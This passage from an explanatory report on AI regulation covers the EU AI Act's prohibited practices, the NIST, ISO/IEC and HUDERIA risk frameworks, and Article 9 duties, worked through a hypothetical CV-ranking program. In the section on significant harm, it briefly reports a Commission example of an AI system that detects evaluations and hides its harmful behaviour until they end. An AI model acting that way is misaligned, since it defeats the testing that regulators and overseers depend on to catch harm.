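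| (c) | Social scoring | Rates or classifies people over time by social behaviour or personal characteristics; the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion | None listed, but lawful evaluation for a specific purpose is outside the ban |
| (d) | Predicting crime | Assesses the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence; relies solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
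| (e) | Scraping faces | Creates or expands a facial recognition database; uses AI to collect faces without a target; takes them from the internet or security cameras | None listed |
| (f) | Emotion recognition | Infers emotions; does so from biometric data; operates in a workplace or educational institution | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Biometric categorisation | Sorts people individually; relies on biometric data; infers race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
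| (h) | Live biometric identification | Identifies people remotely; works in real time; operates in a publicly accessible space; serves law enforcement | Searches for certain victims and missing people; serious threats; suspects in 16 kinds of crime |

None of the Act applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to research before a system reaches the market, or to people who use AI for purely personal reasons.

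### Significant harm

Applying the bans on manipulation and exploitation requires judging the risk in each case. The Act does not define "significant harm", so the European Commission suggests weighing how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises would usually not count as significant harm, but encouragement to self-harm would. Harm that has not yet happened also counts if it is reasonably likely.

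The guidelines set no numerical threshold for severity or likelihood, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same product is illegal.

Suppose a company releases a health advice chatbot that learns to push some users into extreme exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. According to the guidelines, the ban applies if the company took no proper steps to prevent the harm, even if it never meant to cause it. A company that had tested the chatbot and limited its advice would have a much better defence. Safeguards can help keep a product outside this ban, which is unusual for a prohibition.

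The Commission also lists a system that detects when it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Such a system may be illegal if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But an authority would have trouble proving this, because the system behaves well during the tests that would normally supply the evidence.

The threshold is lower for children. One example in the guidelines is a toy that rewards a child with points and praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The Commission recommends precaution where the risk to children or other vulnerable people is uncertain. This protection covers only vulnerability from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Temporary unemployment can count, but loneliness does not, so preying on lonely adults would be banned only if it fell under the general ban on manipulation.

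### Scores and predictions

The ban on social scoring covers practices more familiar in Europe than a national system that rates every citizen. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tax authority assigns parents suspected of child benefit fraud to categories such as "gross negligence", partly on the basis of low income and dual nationality. It then stops their benefits and demands the money back. A footnote cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a similar case.

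Authorities may still use AI to look for benefit fraud, but the law limits which data they use and what they do with the result. A welfare agency may use data that are relevant to a benefit and lawfully collected, but not a claimant's behaviour on social media or the nationality of a spouse. An insurer may raise a driver's premium in proportion to recorded speeding, but a city may not cut residents' benefits because they returned library books late.

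Under the guidelines, providers and deployers must show that their scoring is legitimate, partly by explaining how the system works and where its data come from. The Hague District Court took a similar approach when it held SyRI's secrecy against the Dutch government. The ban applies even if an official reviews each score, as long as the score plays a sufficiently important part in the decision.

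The ban on crime prediction depends heavily on the word "solely". Police may not use AI to predict who will commit terrorism based on age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. But a judge may consult a risk score when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, even if the tool also uses income and employment. Such tools, which resemble those ProPublica investigated in the United States, can stay in use as high-risk systems.

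The Commission anticipated that a police force might try to escape the ban by adding one more piece of information to a profile, and says that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". Forecasts of where burglaries will happen are outside the ban, unless the police use a neighbourhood's score to assess somebody who lives there. Predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations, are also outside it.

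### Two hiring tools

The Act allows the program described earlier that ranks job applicants by their CVs. But it lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the developer must manage risks, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

Suppose the developer adds a second tool, which analyses recorded video interviews and infers from each applicant's face and voice whether they are enthusiastic or nervous. The employer uses these results to decide whom to invite back. The EU bans this second tool because it infers emotions from biometric data in the workplace. The European Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace because applicants have little power compared with an employer. The ban's exceptions for medical and safety purposes do not cover choosing staff.

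The interview tool would still be illegal if it were more accurate. The preamble to the Act raises serious doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions may vary. It also calls the technology intrusive. Greater accuracy would address only the doubts about the science, just as it would address only some of EFF's objections to facial recognition.

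If the ranking program learned from biased hiring decisions, it could do more harm than the interview tool, excluding far more qualified women than the interview tool would misjudge. Legislators allowed ranking because they thought employers could manage its risks, and banned emotion recognition at work because they thought no safeguard was enough. They did not base this distinction on measurements of two products.

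#### The limit to biometric data

Biometric data here means data about the body or physical behaviour, including facial expressions, voice, posture and typing rhythm. The ban would apply if the developer inferred an applicant's enthusiasm from their typing rhythm, but not if it used the words of their cover letter.

The wording of this ban does not mention biometric data. The Commission limits the ban to systems that use such data because the Act defines "emotion recognition system" that way elsewhere, and it argues that the two provisions should match. This reading is reasonable, but it narrows the ban, and the Court of Justice could reject it.

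To fall under the ban, a tool must also infer an emotion. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but it may not infer that they are happy. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so an airline may use a camera that warns a tired pilot. A call centre may detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its staff's. It may use the technology to train staff only if the results never reach the people who decide on promotions and do not affect the job in any other way.

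#### Medical and safety reasons

The exception to the emotion ban is narrow. According to the European Commission, therapeutic use requires a certified medical device. A tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions could qualify, but software that screens staff for burnout or depression would not, even if the employer wanted to help them.

"Safety" means protecting life and health, so a shop could not cite safety as a reason to watch its cashiers for signs of theft. A chemical plant could measure stress in people who handle dangerous substances, but not use the readings to judge their performance.

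An employer with a genuine medical or safety purpose must still, in effect, carry out a small risk assessment before using the exception. The employer must ask whether the system is strictly necessary, whether something less intrusive would work, and how long monitoring should last. The employer's own convenience does not count in favour of the system. The guidelines suggest getting a written expert opinion beforehand.

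### Faces in databases and in crowds

The ban on untargeted scraping of faces comes closest to a simple rule, because it has no harm test and no exception for good purposes. It covers a company that uses software to collect every face it finds on social media, even if the company only wants to help the police. Searching for photographs of one missing person is still legal because that search has a target. Collecting faces one group at a time counts as untargeted if it produces an equivalent database.

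The ban on sorting people is also strict but limited. A company may not claim to infer somebody's religion from their face, but it may label photographs by ethnicity to check whether every group is properly represented. Without this exception, the ban would have obstructed tests for bias, which can help to prevent discrimination.

The Act does permit live identification by police after a series of assessments. The country must first pass a law allowing it. Police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system, and a judge or another independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data.

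In the rights assessment, police must state how long and how often they expect to use the system, who will be affected, what could go wrong and how people can complain. The assessment must cover passers-by and everyone in the reference database as well as the person the police want to find. Police must also compare the harm if they do not use the system with the consequences for people's rights if they do, considering the seriousness, probability and scale of each.

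For example, the European Commission says police may not scan visitors at a city festival in the hope of finding wanted criminals. They may be able to if they have a photograph of a particular man wanted for drug trafficking and reason to expect him there, but they must limit the search to a defined place and period. They may never use live identification to find a shoplifter.

Police therefore need independent approval, unlike Canadian departments. But the EU rules require less public disclosure than Canada's, because police register their systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

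### Objections from rights groups, police and industry

Rights groups objected most strongly to the exceptions for police. Amnesty International said after the December 2023 deal that the failure to ban facial recognition outright set a devastating precedent. Campaigners feared that exceptions would justify installing the cameras and building the databases needed for mass surveillance, which later governments could use more freely. The usual reply, that each use needs legal authority and independent approval, addresses the worry about individual searches better than the worry about infrastructure. The guidelines confirm that police may install cameras capable of live identification at a main railway station without prior authorisation under the Act, as long as the equipment meets the high-risk requirements.

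The case for police use was strongest in rare emergencies. France and other governments that defended the exceptions argued that officers should be able to use technology that could find a kidnapped child or stop a terrorist attack. Parliament's total ban would have prevented such uses. Opponents replied that finding one person means scanning everyone who passes, and that errors could affect some groups more than others. The final Act reflects both arguments by permitting targeted searches and forbidding general ones.

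Predictive policing caused a similar dispute. The European Commission acknowledges that prediction can help police forces with few resources work more efficiently, but warns that relying on historical records can reproduce old biases and miss facts about the individual. The compromise barely restricts forecasts of where crime will occur. Critics can fairly object that patrols sent repeatedly to the same districts will record more crime there, and that police will then use those records to justify more patrols.

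Companies complained mainly about vague wording. The Act does not define "subliminal techniques" or "significant harm", although breaking a ban carries the highest fines in the Act. Advertisers and lenders had reason to wonder whether ordinary targeting or credit scoring would become illegal. According to the guidelines, both fall outside the bans if the data are relevant and the companies follow consumer and data protection law. The guidelines also say that the bans should be interpreted narrowly.

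The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecommunications and energy, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The Commission says the same and treats its own examples as only indicative. Even with this guidance, a company near the boundary still has to assess its product and risk being wrong.

### Banning a category or assessing each use

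The best argument for banning whole categories is that some harms should not be weighed against benefits. Suppose an employer shows that inferring workers' feelings from their faces raises output by 5 percent and that most workers do not mind. Someone who believes people have a right to keep their feelings private at work would say the 5 percent is irrelevant. In an impact assessment, this right tends to be one consideration among many, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

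Assessments can also be manipulated, as the Canadian deduction for safeguards illustrates. A company in the EU could try this by calling emotion monitoring a wellbeing programme, but the label would not exempt it from the ban, because wellbeing is not a medical reason.

However, the dignity argument explains only part of Article 5. Legislators weighed security against rights when they wrote the exceptions for live identification, and the Commission describes the result as a balance. If scanning a crowd violated dignity in a way that no benefit could outweigh, finding a drug trafficker could not justify it. The argument fits much better with the ban on inferring people's religion or sexual orientation from their bodies.

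The main argument for assessing each use is that bans on categories catch harmless uses and miss harmful ones. The emotion ban covers software that monitors the mood of video meetings to prevent conflict, even though some teams might want it. It does not cover a shop that reads its customers' faces to sell them more. The scraping ban protects faces but not voices. The ban on biometric categorisation does not cover software that guesses people's religion from headscarves or crosses, because clothing is not biometric data, even though the resulting discrimination is just as harmful.

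Some of this imprecision is unavoidable in a rule that people can follow without hiring an expert. A speed limit also stops some drivers who would have been safe. But the comparison only holds for rules that are as clear as a speed limit. The scraping ban is fairly clear, while the ban on manipulation has many of the drawbacks of case-by-case assessment.

Bans can also become outdated. The emotion ban does not cover written messages, so it may matter less if employers can learn almost as much about workers' moods from those as from faces and voices. The Act partly addresses this problem in two ways. It describes practices in general terms, so the bans can apply to general-purpose systems and, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, to AI agents and later kinds of AI. The Commission must also consider once a year whether the list needs changing and report to legislators, according to the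 law firm WilmerHale's guide *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). But the Commission cannot add a ban by itself, so a new one requires new legislation, as happened for the first time in 2026.

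## 2021 to 2026: frameworks from NIST, ISO and the Council of Europe

While EU legislators negotiated their list of bans, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ISO and the Council of Europe each wrote general methods for assessing AI. ISO writes its AI standards jointly with IEC, as it did Guide 51. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, has 46 member countries and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. None of the three can compel a company to use its methods, and all largely leave the user to decide how much risk is acceptable.

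### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law, and NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

An organisation governs AI risk by deciding who is responsible for it, training those people and writing policies for them. It also draws up an inventory of its AI systems. An employer doing this might discover that two departments had bought different programs for ranking job applicants.

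In mapping, a team records what a single system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. The team then uses incident reports, experience with similar systems and comments from outsiders to list the possible impacts and the likelihood and magnitude of each. NIST expects the organisation to then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

Measuring means testing the system before release and regularly afterwards. Testers document the results along with their uncertainty, which can change the conclusion. Suppose they submit 200 pairs of CVs to the CV-ranking program and find one pair in which only the man's version makes the shortlist. The observed rate is 1 in 200, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. A developer that had promised to tolerate at most 1 in 100 could not yet be confident that it had kept the promise. It would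 need about 300 pairs without a failure.

To manage the risks, the organisation ranks them and writes a plan with a response to each. It can reduce a risk, avoid it, transfer it to someone else or accept it.

Under NIST's framework, organisations may carry out the functions in almost any order and select only some of the categories within them. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses the framework when it has adopted only a small part of it.

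NIST also points out that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, because the answer depends on values. For example, a developer that wants to test for sex bias needs to know the sex of real applicants, which reduces their privacy.

### NIST's advice to stop

When a system presents unacceptable risk, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying it "until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples are systems that are about to have significant negative impacts, are already causing severe harm or present catastrophic risks. This is closer to a suspension than to the EU's bans, which usually apply even if safeguards improve.

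The advice depends on the word "unacceptable", but NIST does not define how much risk is acceptable. It tells organisations to follow any limits set by law or industry rules, and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance for themselves. Different industries need different limits, since an error rate that is harmless in a program that recommends films could be deadly in one that doses medicine. However, many uses of AI have no limits set by law or industry rules.

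NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It also notes that residual risk directly affects users and other people. The developer's own risk tolerance determines whether the CV-ranking program goes on sale, but the women the program wrongly rejects bear most of the harm.

NIST warns that a risk an organisation cannot measure is not necessarily high or low, but it does not tell teams what to do about such a risk. By contrast, Canada's questionnaire and the Dutch ruling on SyRI each settled who is disadvantaged when information is missing.

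NIST acknowledges that using its voluntary framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives or make its managers accountable.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

NIST has added to the framework since 2023. In July 2024 it published a profile (a version of the framework for a particular use) for AI that generates text, images and other content. In April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported that NIST had also drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests, and that the draft was open for comment until October.

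In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework's main text. The 2023 version has a category on workforce diversity, partly because people with different backgrounds are more likely to notice problems that others would miss. Organisations can still recruit mixed teams without NIST's advice, but the episode shows that a government can change what a voluntary tool directs assessors to look for.

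On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions. SI stands for super intelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people but here seems to be a new name for AI in general. NIST's topic page is now also called *Super intelligence*, and its illustration includes symbols for health, energy, cars and manufacturing.

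### Three ISO/IEC standards

ISO and IEC cover AI risk in several documents. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance on managing that risk. It follows the structure of ISO 31000, the general standard that defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, and adds sources of risk typical of AI, such as poor training data. Organisations cannot be certified against it because it contains advice and no requirements.

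ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which it runs its work on AI. The organisation must set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An independent certification company can check whether the organisation meets these requirements and issue a certificate.

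ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on AI impact assessments. It covers when to do one, whom to involve and what to write down, including foreseeable misuse. A company seeking a 42001 certificate could use 23894 for its risk assessment and 42005 for its impact assessment, but it may use other methods.

These frameworks suit a product with a defined purpose better than a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 mainly address narrow AI, and that ISO and IEC largely developed such standards before general-purpose systems emerged. A team can list the foreseeable misuses of a program that ranks warehouse applicants, but the same list for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and controls other programs has no obvious end.

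### What a 42001 certificate shows

A certificate shows that auditors found the organisation's management system met the standard when they inspected it. This gives customers some assurance about how the organisation will handle problems. If a recruiter reports that the ranking program is rejecting too many women, a certified developer should have a procedure for recording the complaint, a person responsible for it and a reason to fix the cause before the next audit.

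Auditors check whether the developer has a process for testing its products and follows it, so the certificate does not show that the ranking program is fair, accurate or safe. The auditors do not have to submit paired CVs themselves, and because they work from samples of records, they may never have opened the file on this product.

A certificate also does not show how strict the developer is. If one company tolerates a biased result in 1 pair of CVs out of 100 and another tolerates 1 in 10,000, both can document their criteria, apply them consistently and receive the same certificate, though the first company's product may discriminate a hundred times as often.

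The certificate covers only the activities named in its scope. A large company could certify the division that sells cloud computing and leave out the one that sells hiring software. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should read the scope and ask for the acceptance criterion, the impact assessment and the test results for the product it wants, which give more information about the product than the certificate does.

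### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe's method, HUDERIA, begins with the people an AI system could harm. It assesses risks and impacts from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. It reached the Council in September 2021, according to The Embassy of Good Science's *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*. The Council's governing committee approved the basic method in February 2025 and the first set of supporting materials a year later. Both appear in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which public bodies and companies can use in whole or in part.

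#### Context-based risk analysis

The team first gathers risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. It looks for them in the system's field of use, its design and its deployment. The CV-ranking program is used in hiring, which has a long history of discrimination. The developer trained it on biased decisions, and recruiters read only the applications it ranks near the top.

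The team then maps the possible effects on people's rights and sorts the system into a category. If harm is unlikely or insignificant, the assessment can end. If serious harm is possible, the team continues the assessment. If the use is incompatible with human rights, the team should not develop or deploy the system and need not assess it further.

A set of "zero questions" helps with this decision. The team considers whether an existing process would do the job better, whether good enough data exist, whether it has the staff and money to control the risks, and how others could misuse the system. An employer with 60 applicants might conclude that its recruiters can read the CVs themselves.

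The Council of Europe combines two tests here. The first weighs a system's benefits against its risks, so a large enough benefit can justify some risk. The second is whether the use is compatible with human rights at all. This resembles the argument for banning whole categories of AI, except that the project team applies the test to its own project.

#### Stakeholder engagement

Next, the team can consult the people the system might affect, especially those who are most at risk or have little influence over its design. For the ranking program, women returning from parental leave might point out the gap in their CVs and ask how it affects their ranking. Developers who had never taken such leave could easily miss the problem.

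Team members also reflect on how their own education, income and background might limit what they notice. The Council suggests publishing the findings as part of good engagement, but the consultation is optional.

#### Risk and impact assessment

In the third part, the team works out how each harm could happen and then rates it on four variables. The first three together make up severity.

| Variable | What the team estimates | Example for the ranking program |
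|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is, and who would suffer it most acutely | A lost interview hurts more after a year without work |
| Scope | How many people it affects, what share of each group, and for how long | Every applicant to every employer that uses the program |
| Reversibility | How much effort it would take to restore people to their earlier position | An employer can reconsider an applicant before it fills the job, but hardly afterwards |
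| Probability | How likely the harm is, from data and expert judgment | The failure rate in tests with paired CVs |

The share of a group that is harmed matters because totals can hide harm concentrated in a small group. For example, the program might wrongly reject 400 of 10,000 applicants with unbroken careers and 40 of 50 who have taken parental leave. Ten times as many people are wrongly rejected in the first group, but the rate is 4 percent in that group and 80 percent in the second. The team should also consider the cumulative effect if many employers use similar programs, since the same applicant could then lose one interview after another.

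The Council provides no formula for combining the four ratings. A team may use numbers, a risk matrix, fixed rules or a written judgment, and the choice of method can determine the result. Suppose a team multiplies seriousness by the number of people affected. A short delay for 10,000 applicants, with a seriousness of 1, scores 10,000. A false accusation of fraud against 50 applicants, with a seriousness of 100, scores 5,000, so the team would deal with the delay first. The Council suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and mild harm to many. A team could do this with a rule that gives any grave harm the highest priority, however few people it affects.

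#### Mitigation plan

Finally, the team plans what to do about each harm, in a fixed order of preference: avoid it, reduce it, restore the people affected, or compensate them. The developer of the ranking program could avoid one harm by no longer using career gaps in the score. Recruiters could reduce other harms by checking a sample of rejected CVs. A wrongly rejected applicant could get a new hearing or, if the job has gone, money.

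At this stage the team can also return to the zero questions, so it can still abandon a project that passed the first check. The team then reviews its assessment throughout the system's life, and more often if circumstances change quickly.

### The treaty clause on bans

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under the article's fourth paragraph, a party that considers certain uses of AI incompatible with those values must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or some other measure.

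The clause requires a government to consider a ban, but not to adopt one. The government decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, and it may choose a milder measure even for those. Still, the clause connects assessment with prohibition in a way that a voluntary framework cannot. A government that had publicly called a use incompatible with human rights would have to show that it had at least considered banning it.

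HUDERIA is not automatically connected to this duty. The Council of Europe describes it as guidance without legal effect, and a country can use a different method to implement the treaty. HUDERIA does not require a company to tell anyone if its assessment finds that its project is incompatible with human rights.

The treaty is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have also signed. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The treaty needs five, including at least three from Council members, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the encyclopedia entry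 *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a Council member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are.

Parties also have some choice about how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, which already bans some uses, so ratification may change little there. The clause could matter more in a country that has never considered which uses to prohibit.

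### Who bears the risk and who accepts it

The three approaches differ more in whose harm they count than in who decides.

| | Whose risk counts | Who sets the acceptance criterion | Can it end in "do not deploy"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | People, organisations, society and the environment | The organisation, within the law and industry rules | Yes, until it can manage the risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, with a separate assessment of effects on people and society | The organisation | Yes, if its own criteria lead to that decision |
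| HUDERIA | The people affected, democracy and the rule of law | Public authorities or the project team | Yes, at the first check or when planning mitigation |

Of the three methods, HUDERIA puts the most emphasis on affected people, but none of the three gives them a veto. An employer using HUDERIA could consult applicants, hear that nearly all of them object to the ranking program, record their objections and deploy it anyway. Any of the methods can help an organisation justify stopping a project, but an organisation that wants to continue can usually set its criterion so that the project passes.

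Self-assessment has advantages. The developer knows its system better than an outsider and can act before anyone is hurt. A private assessment may also be franker than one a regulator or court will read. These advantages are greatest when the organisation's interests coincide with those of the people affected, as when a faulty product would ruin its reputation, and smallest when the harm is profitable or hard to see, as with rejected applicants, who seldom learn the reason.

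### Evidence on use

Published work on these frameworks covers what organisations should do in much more detail than what happens when they try. In its 2023 framework, NIST left the question of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy for future evaluation, and encouraged users to evaluate their own progress in the meantime. It listed clearer decisions about whether to deploy a system as one of the expected benefits, but gave no measurements.

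NIST collects examples of organisations that use its framework. These show that the framework is usable but not how common serious use is, because organisations with a success to report are the most likely to contribute. A count of ISO 42001 certificates would be more objective, but it would measure management systems rather than product safety. HUDERIA is too new to have much of a record. The Council of Europe launched a training academy and an online platform for it in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*. When the Council published the method in April 2026, it had not yet written the detailed materials on consulting stakeholders.

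NIST and ISO/IEC want developers to set out how people will use a system, and Ziosi and colleagues add that decision-makers must consider foreseeable misuse. There is some evidence that organisations neglect this basic work. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' published descriptions of intended uses and limits were uneven, and that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems.

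No published study appears to have tested whether different teams reach the same result when they apply the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42005 or HUDERIA to the same system. Disagreement is likely, because Cox showed that two people using the same matrix can give opposite ratings to one risk, and HUDERIA lets each team choose its own way of combining ratings. The Council also advises assessors to reflect on their backgrounds, which implies that different people will notice different harms. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving ten teams the same file on a hiring program and comparing their ratings and decisions.

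There appears to be no study that measures whether any of these frameworks changes decisions, for example by comparing how many projects similar organisations cancel with and without one. Such a study would be hard to do because companies seldom announce the products they decided not to build. The nearest comparison is Canada's published assessments, which include no documented case of an assessment stopping a project.

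## 2021 to 2026: laws that require risk to be assessed and managed

The methods of NIST, ISO and the Council of Europe are voluntary, but New York City, the EU and Colorado passed laws that require companies to assess the risk of some AI systems. New York City has enforced its law since July 2023, so it provides the best evidence so far of what compulsory assessment achieves. The EU's law is much more detailed, but its main duties won't apply to hiring software until December 2027. Colorado replaced its original law before that law took effect.

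### Which systems count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the ranking program described earlier falls under Annex III.

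A provider can still declare that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must pose no significant risk of harm and meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgment.
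- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that converts CVs to a common layout might not count as high-risk. The ranking program does, because it profiles applicants by scoring them on their personal data, and systems that profile people are always high-risk.

The provider needs no permission to make this declaration, but it must write down its reasons before selling the system, show them to an authority on request, and enter the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the database entry, which would have left authorities without a list of the companies that had exempted themselves. Parliament and the national governments kept the requirement but simplified it, according to the law firm Cooley.

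An early study suggested that companies would struggle to classify their AI systems. In March 2023 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, published its classification of 106 business systems under the draft rules. It rated 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as not high-risk, and couldn't classify the other 40 percent. The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18 to 58 percent, while the Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, policing or product safety. The sample did not represent all European AI, and legislators later changed the text, so the study is better evidence of confusion about classification than of how many systems are high-risk under the final Act.

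The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported, and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with whether the software is an AI system and what purpose its provider has specified. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, warns companies to check again if they ruled a system out as high-risk because it "only ranks, filters, or prepares inputs" for a human decision. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy expected the final version by the end of 2026.

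Legislators also settled part of the product safety question themselves when they amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that under the amended Act, AI is not a safety component if it only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people.

### What Article 9 requires

The provider of a high-risk AI system must run a risk management system for as long as the product exists. The required steps follow the same cycle as Guide 51, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the full text.

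The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use it as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Once the system is on sale, the provider must also evaluate any further risks that appear in data from actual use.

The provider then chooses measures in order of preference, starting with design, which must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it adds controls for risks it can't eliminate. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training, taking into account what they are likely to know. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be acceptable.

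The system must be tested before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For the ranking program, these might include 17-year-olds who apply for apprenticeships.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It doesn't cover, for example, the risk that a recruiter will ignore the program and reject women anyway.

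#### Who judges the risk acceptable

The article requires the provider to take measures so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges this or by what standard. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a paper written during the negotiations, called the Commission's original version unworkable because it required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. The paper recommended taking reasonableness, costs and benefits into account, involving affected people more, and having regulators provide more guidance.

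The final text follows part of this advice. It limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, and requires design changes only as far as they are technically feasible. But it gives no method for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. For example, Article 9 doesn't settle whether a provider must halve a small risk of discrimination if doing so would double the price of its product.

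### The hiring program under Article 9

A hypothetical example shows how the duties fit together. A company plans to start selling its ranking program to warehouse operators in 2028. Past hiring decisions favoured men, so the company lists sex discrimination as a foreseeable risk. It also foresees that an employer might use the program to choose which current staff to dismiss.

Before testing, the company sets a metric and a threshold. The metric is the failure rate across pairs of CVs that differ in one characteristic, where a failure means that only the CV without the disadvantage is shortlisted. The threshold is 1 in 100, and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval must be below it. The company applies the same threshold to the combined failure rate from all causes.

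The first version fails in 60 of 2,000 pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. As a design measure, the company retrains the program on corrected data, and the next test gives 10 failures in 2,000 pairs. To prevent the misuse, it makes the software accept only CVs attached to an open vacancy. Before it starts selling the software, the company also warns employers in the instructions against reading only the top of the list.

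Six months later, the company analyses records from its customers. It finds that 20 percent of applicants with unbroken careers made a shortlist (1,600 of 8,000), compared with 8 percent of those who had taken parental leave (32 of 400). The two groups might differ in other ways, so the company builds 2,000 new pairs that differ only in a year of parental leave. In 240 of them, only the version without the leave makes the shortlist, because the program has been recording the leave as unemployment.

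This reopens the assessment. The company adds the hazard to its register, teaches the program to recognise parental leave and tests again.

| Version | Difference within each pair | Failures in 2,000 pairs | 95% interval | Below 1 in 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Sex | 60 | 2.3–3.8% | No |
| Retrained, then sold | Sex | 10 | 0.2–0.9% | Yes |
| The version on sale | Parental leave | 240 | 10.6–13.5% | No |
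| Corrected after launch | Parental leave | 8 | 0.2–0.8% | Yes |

Each hazard now passes on its own, but the overall risk may not. A woman who has taken leave is exposed to both errors. If the errors seldom coincide, their rates add up to 0.9 percent, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.4 percent, so the company can't be confident that it has met its limit. It therefore removes career gaps from the score. CVs that differ only in a career gap then get the same score, and the combined rate falls to the rate for sex alone.

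The company followed every step before launch and still sold a program that penalised parents, because it tested only for the hazard it had thought of. An authority could fairly argue that the problem with parental leave was foreseeable in a hiring tool. Every version in the table would have passed if the limit had been 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 100.

Some bias tests need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or disability. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI.

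### The deployer's assessment

Some risks depend on where and how an organisation uses a system, and the provider can't see these from its office. The Act therefore requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six elements:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
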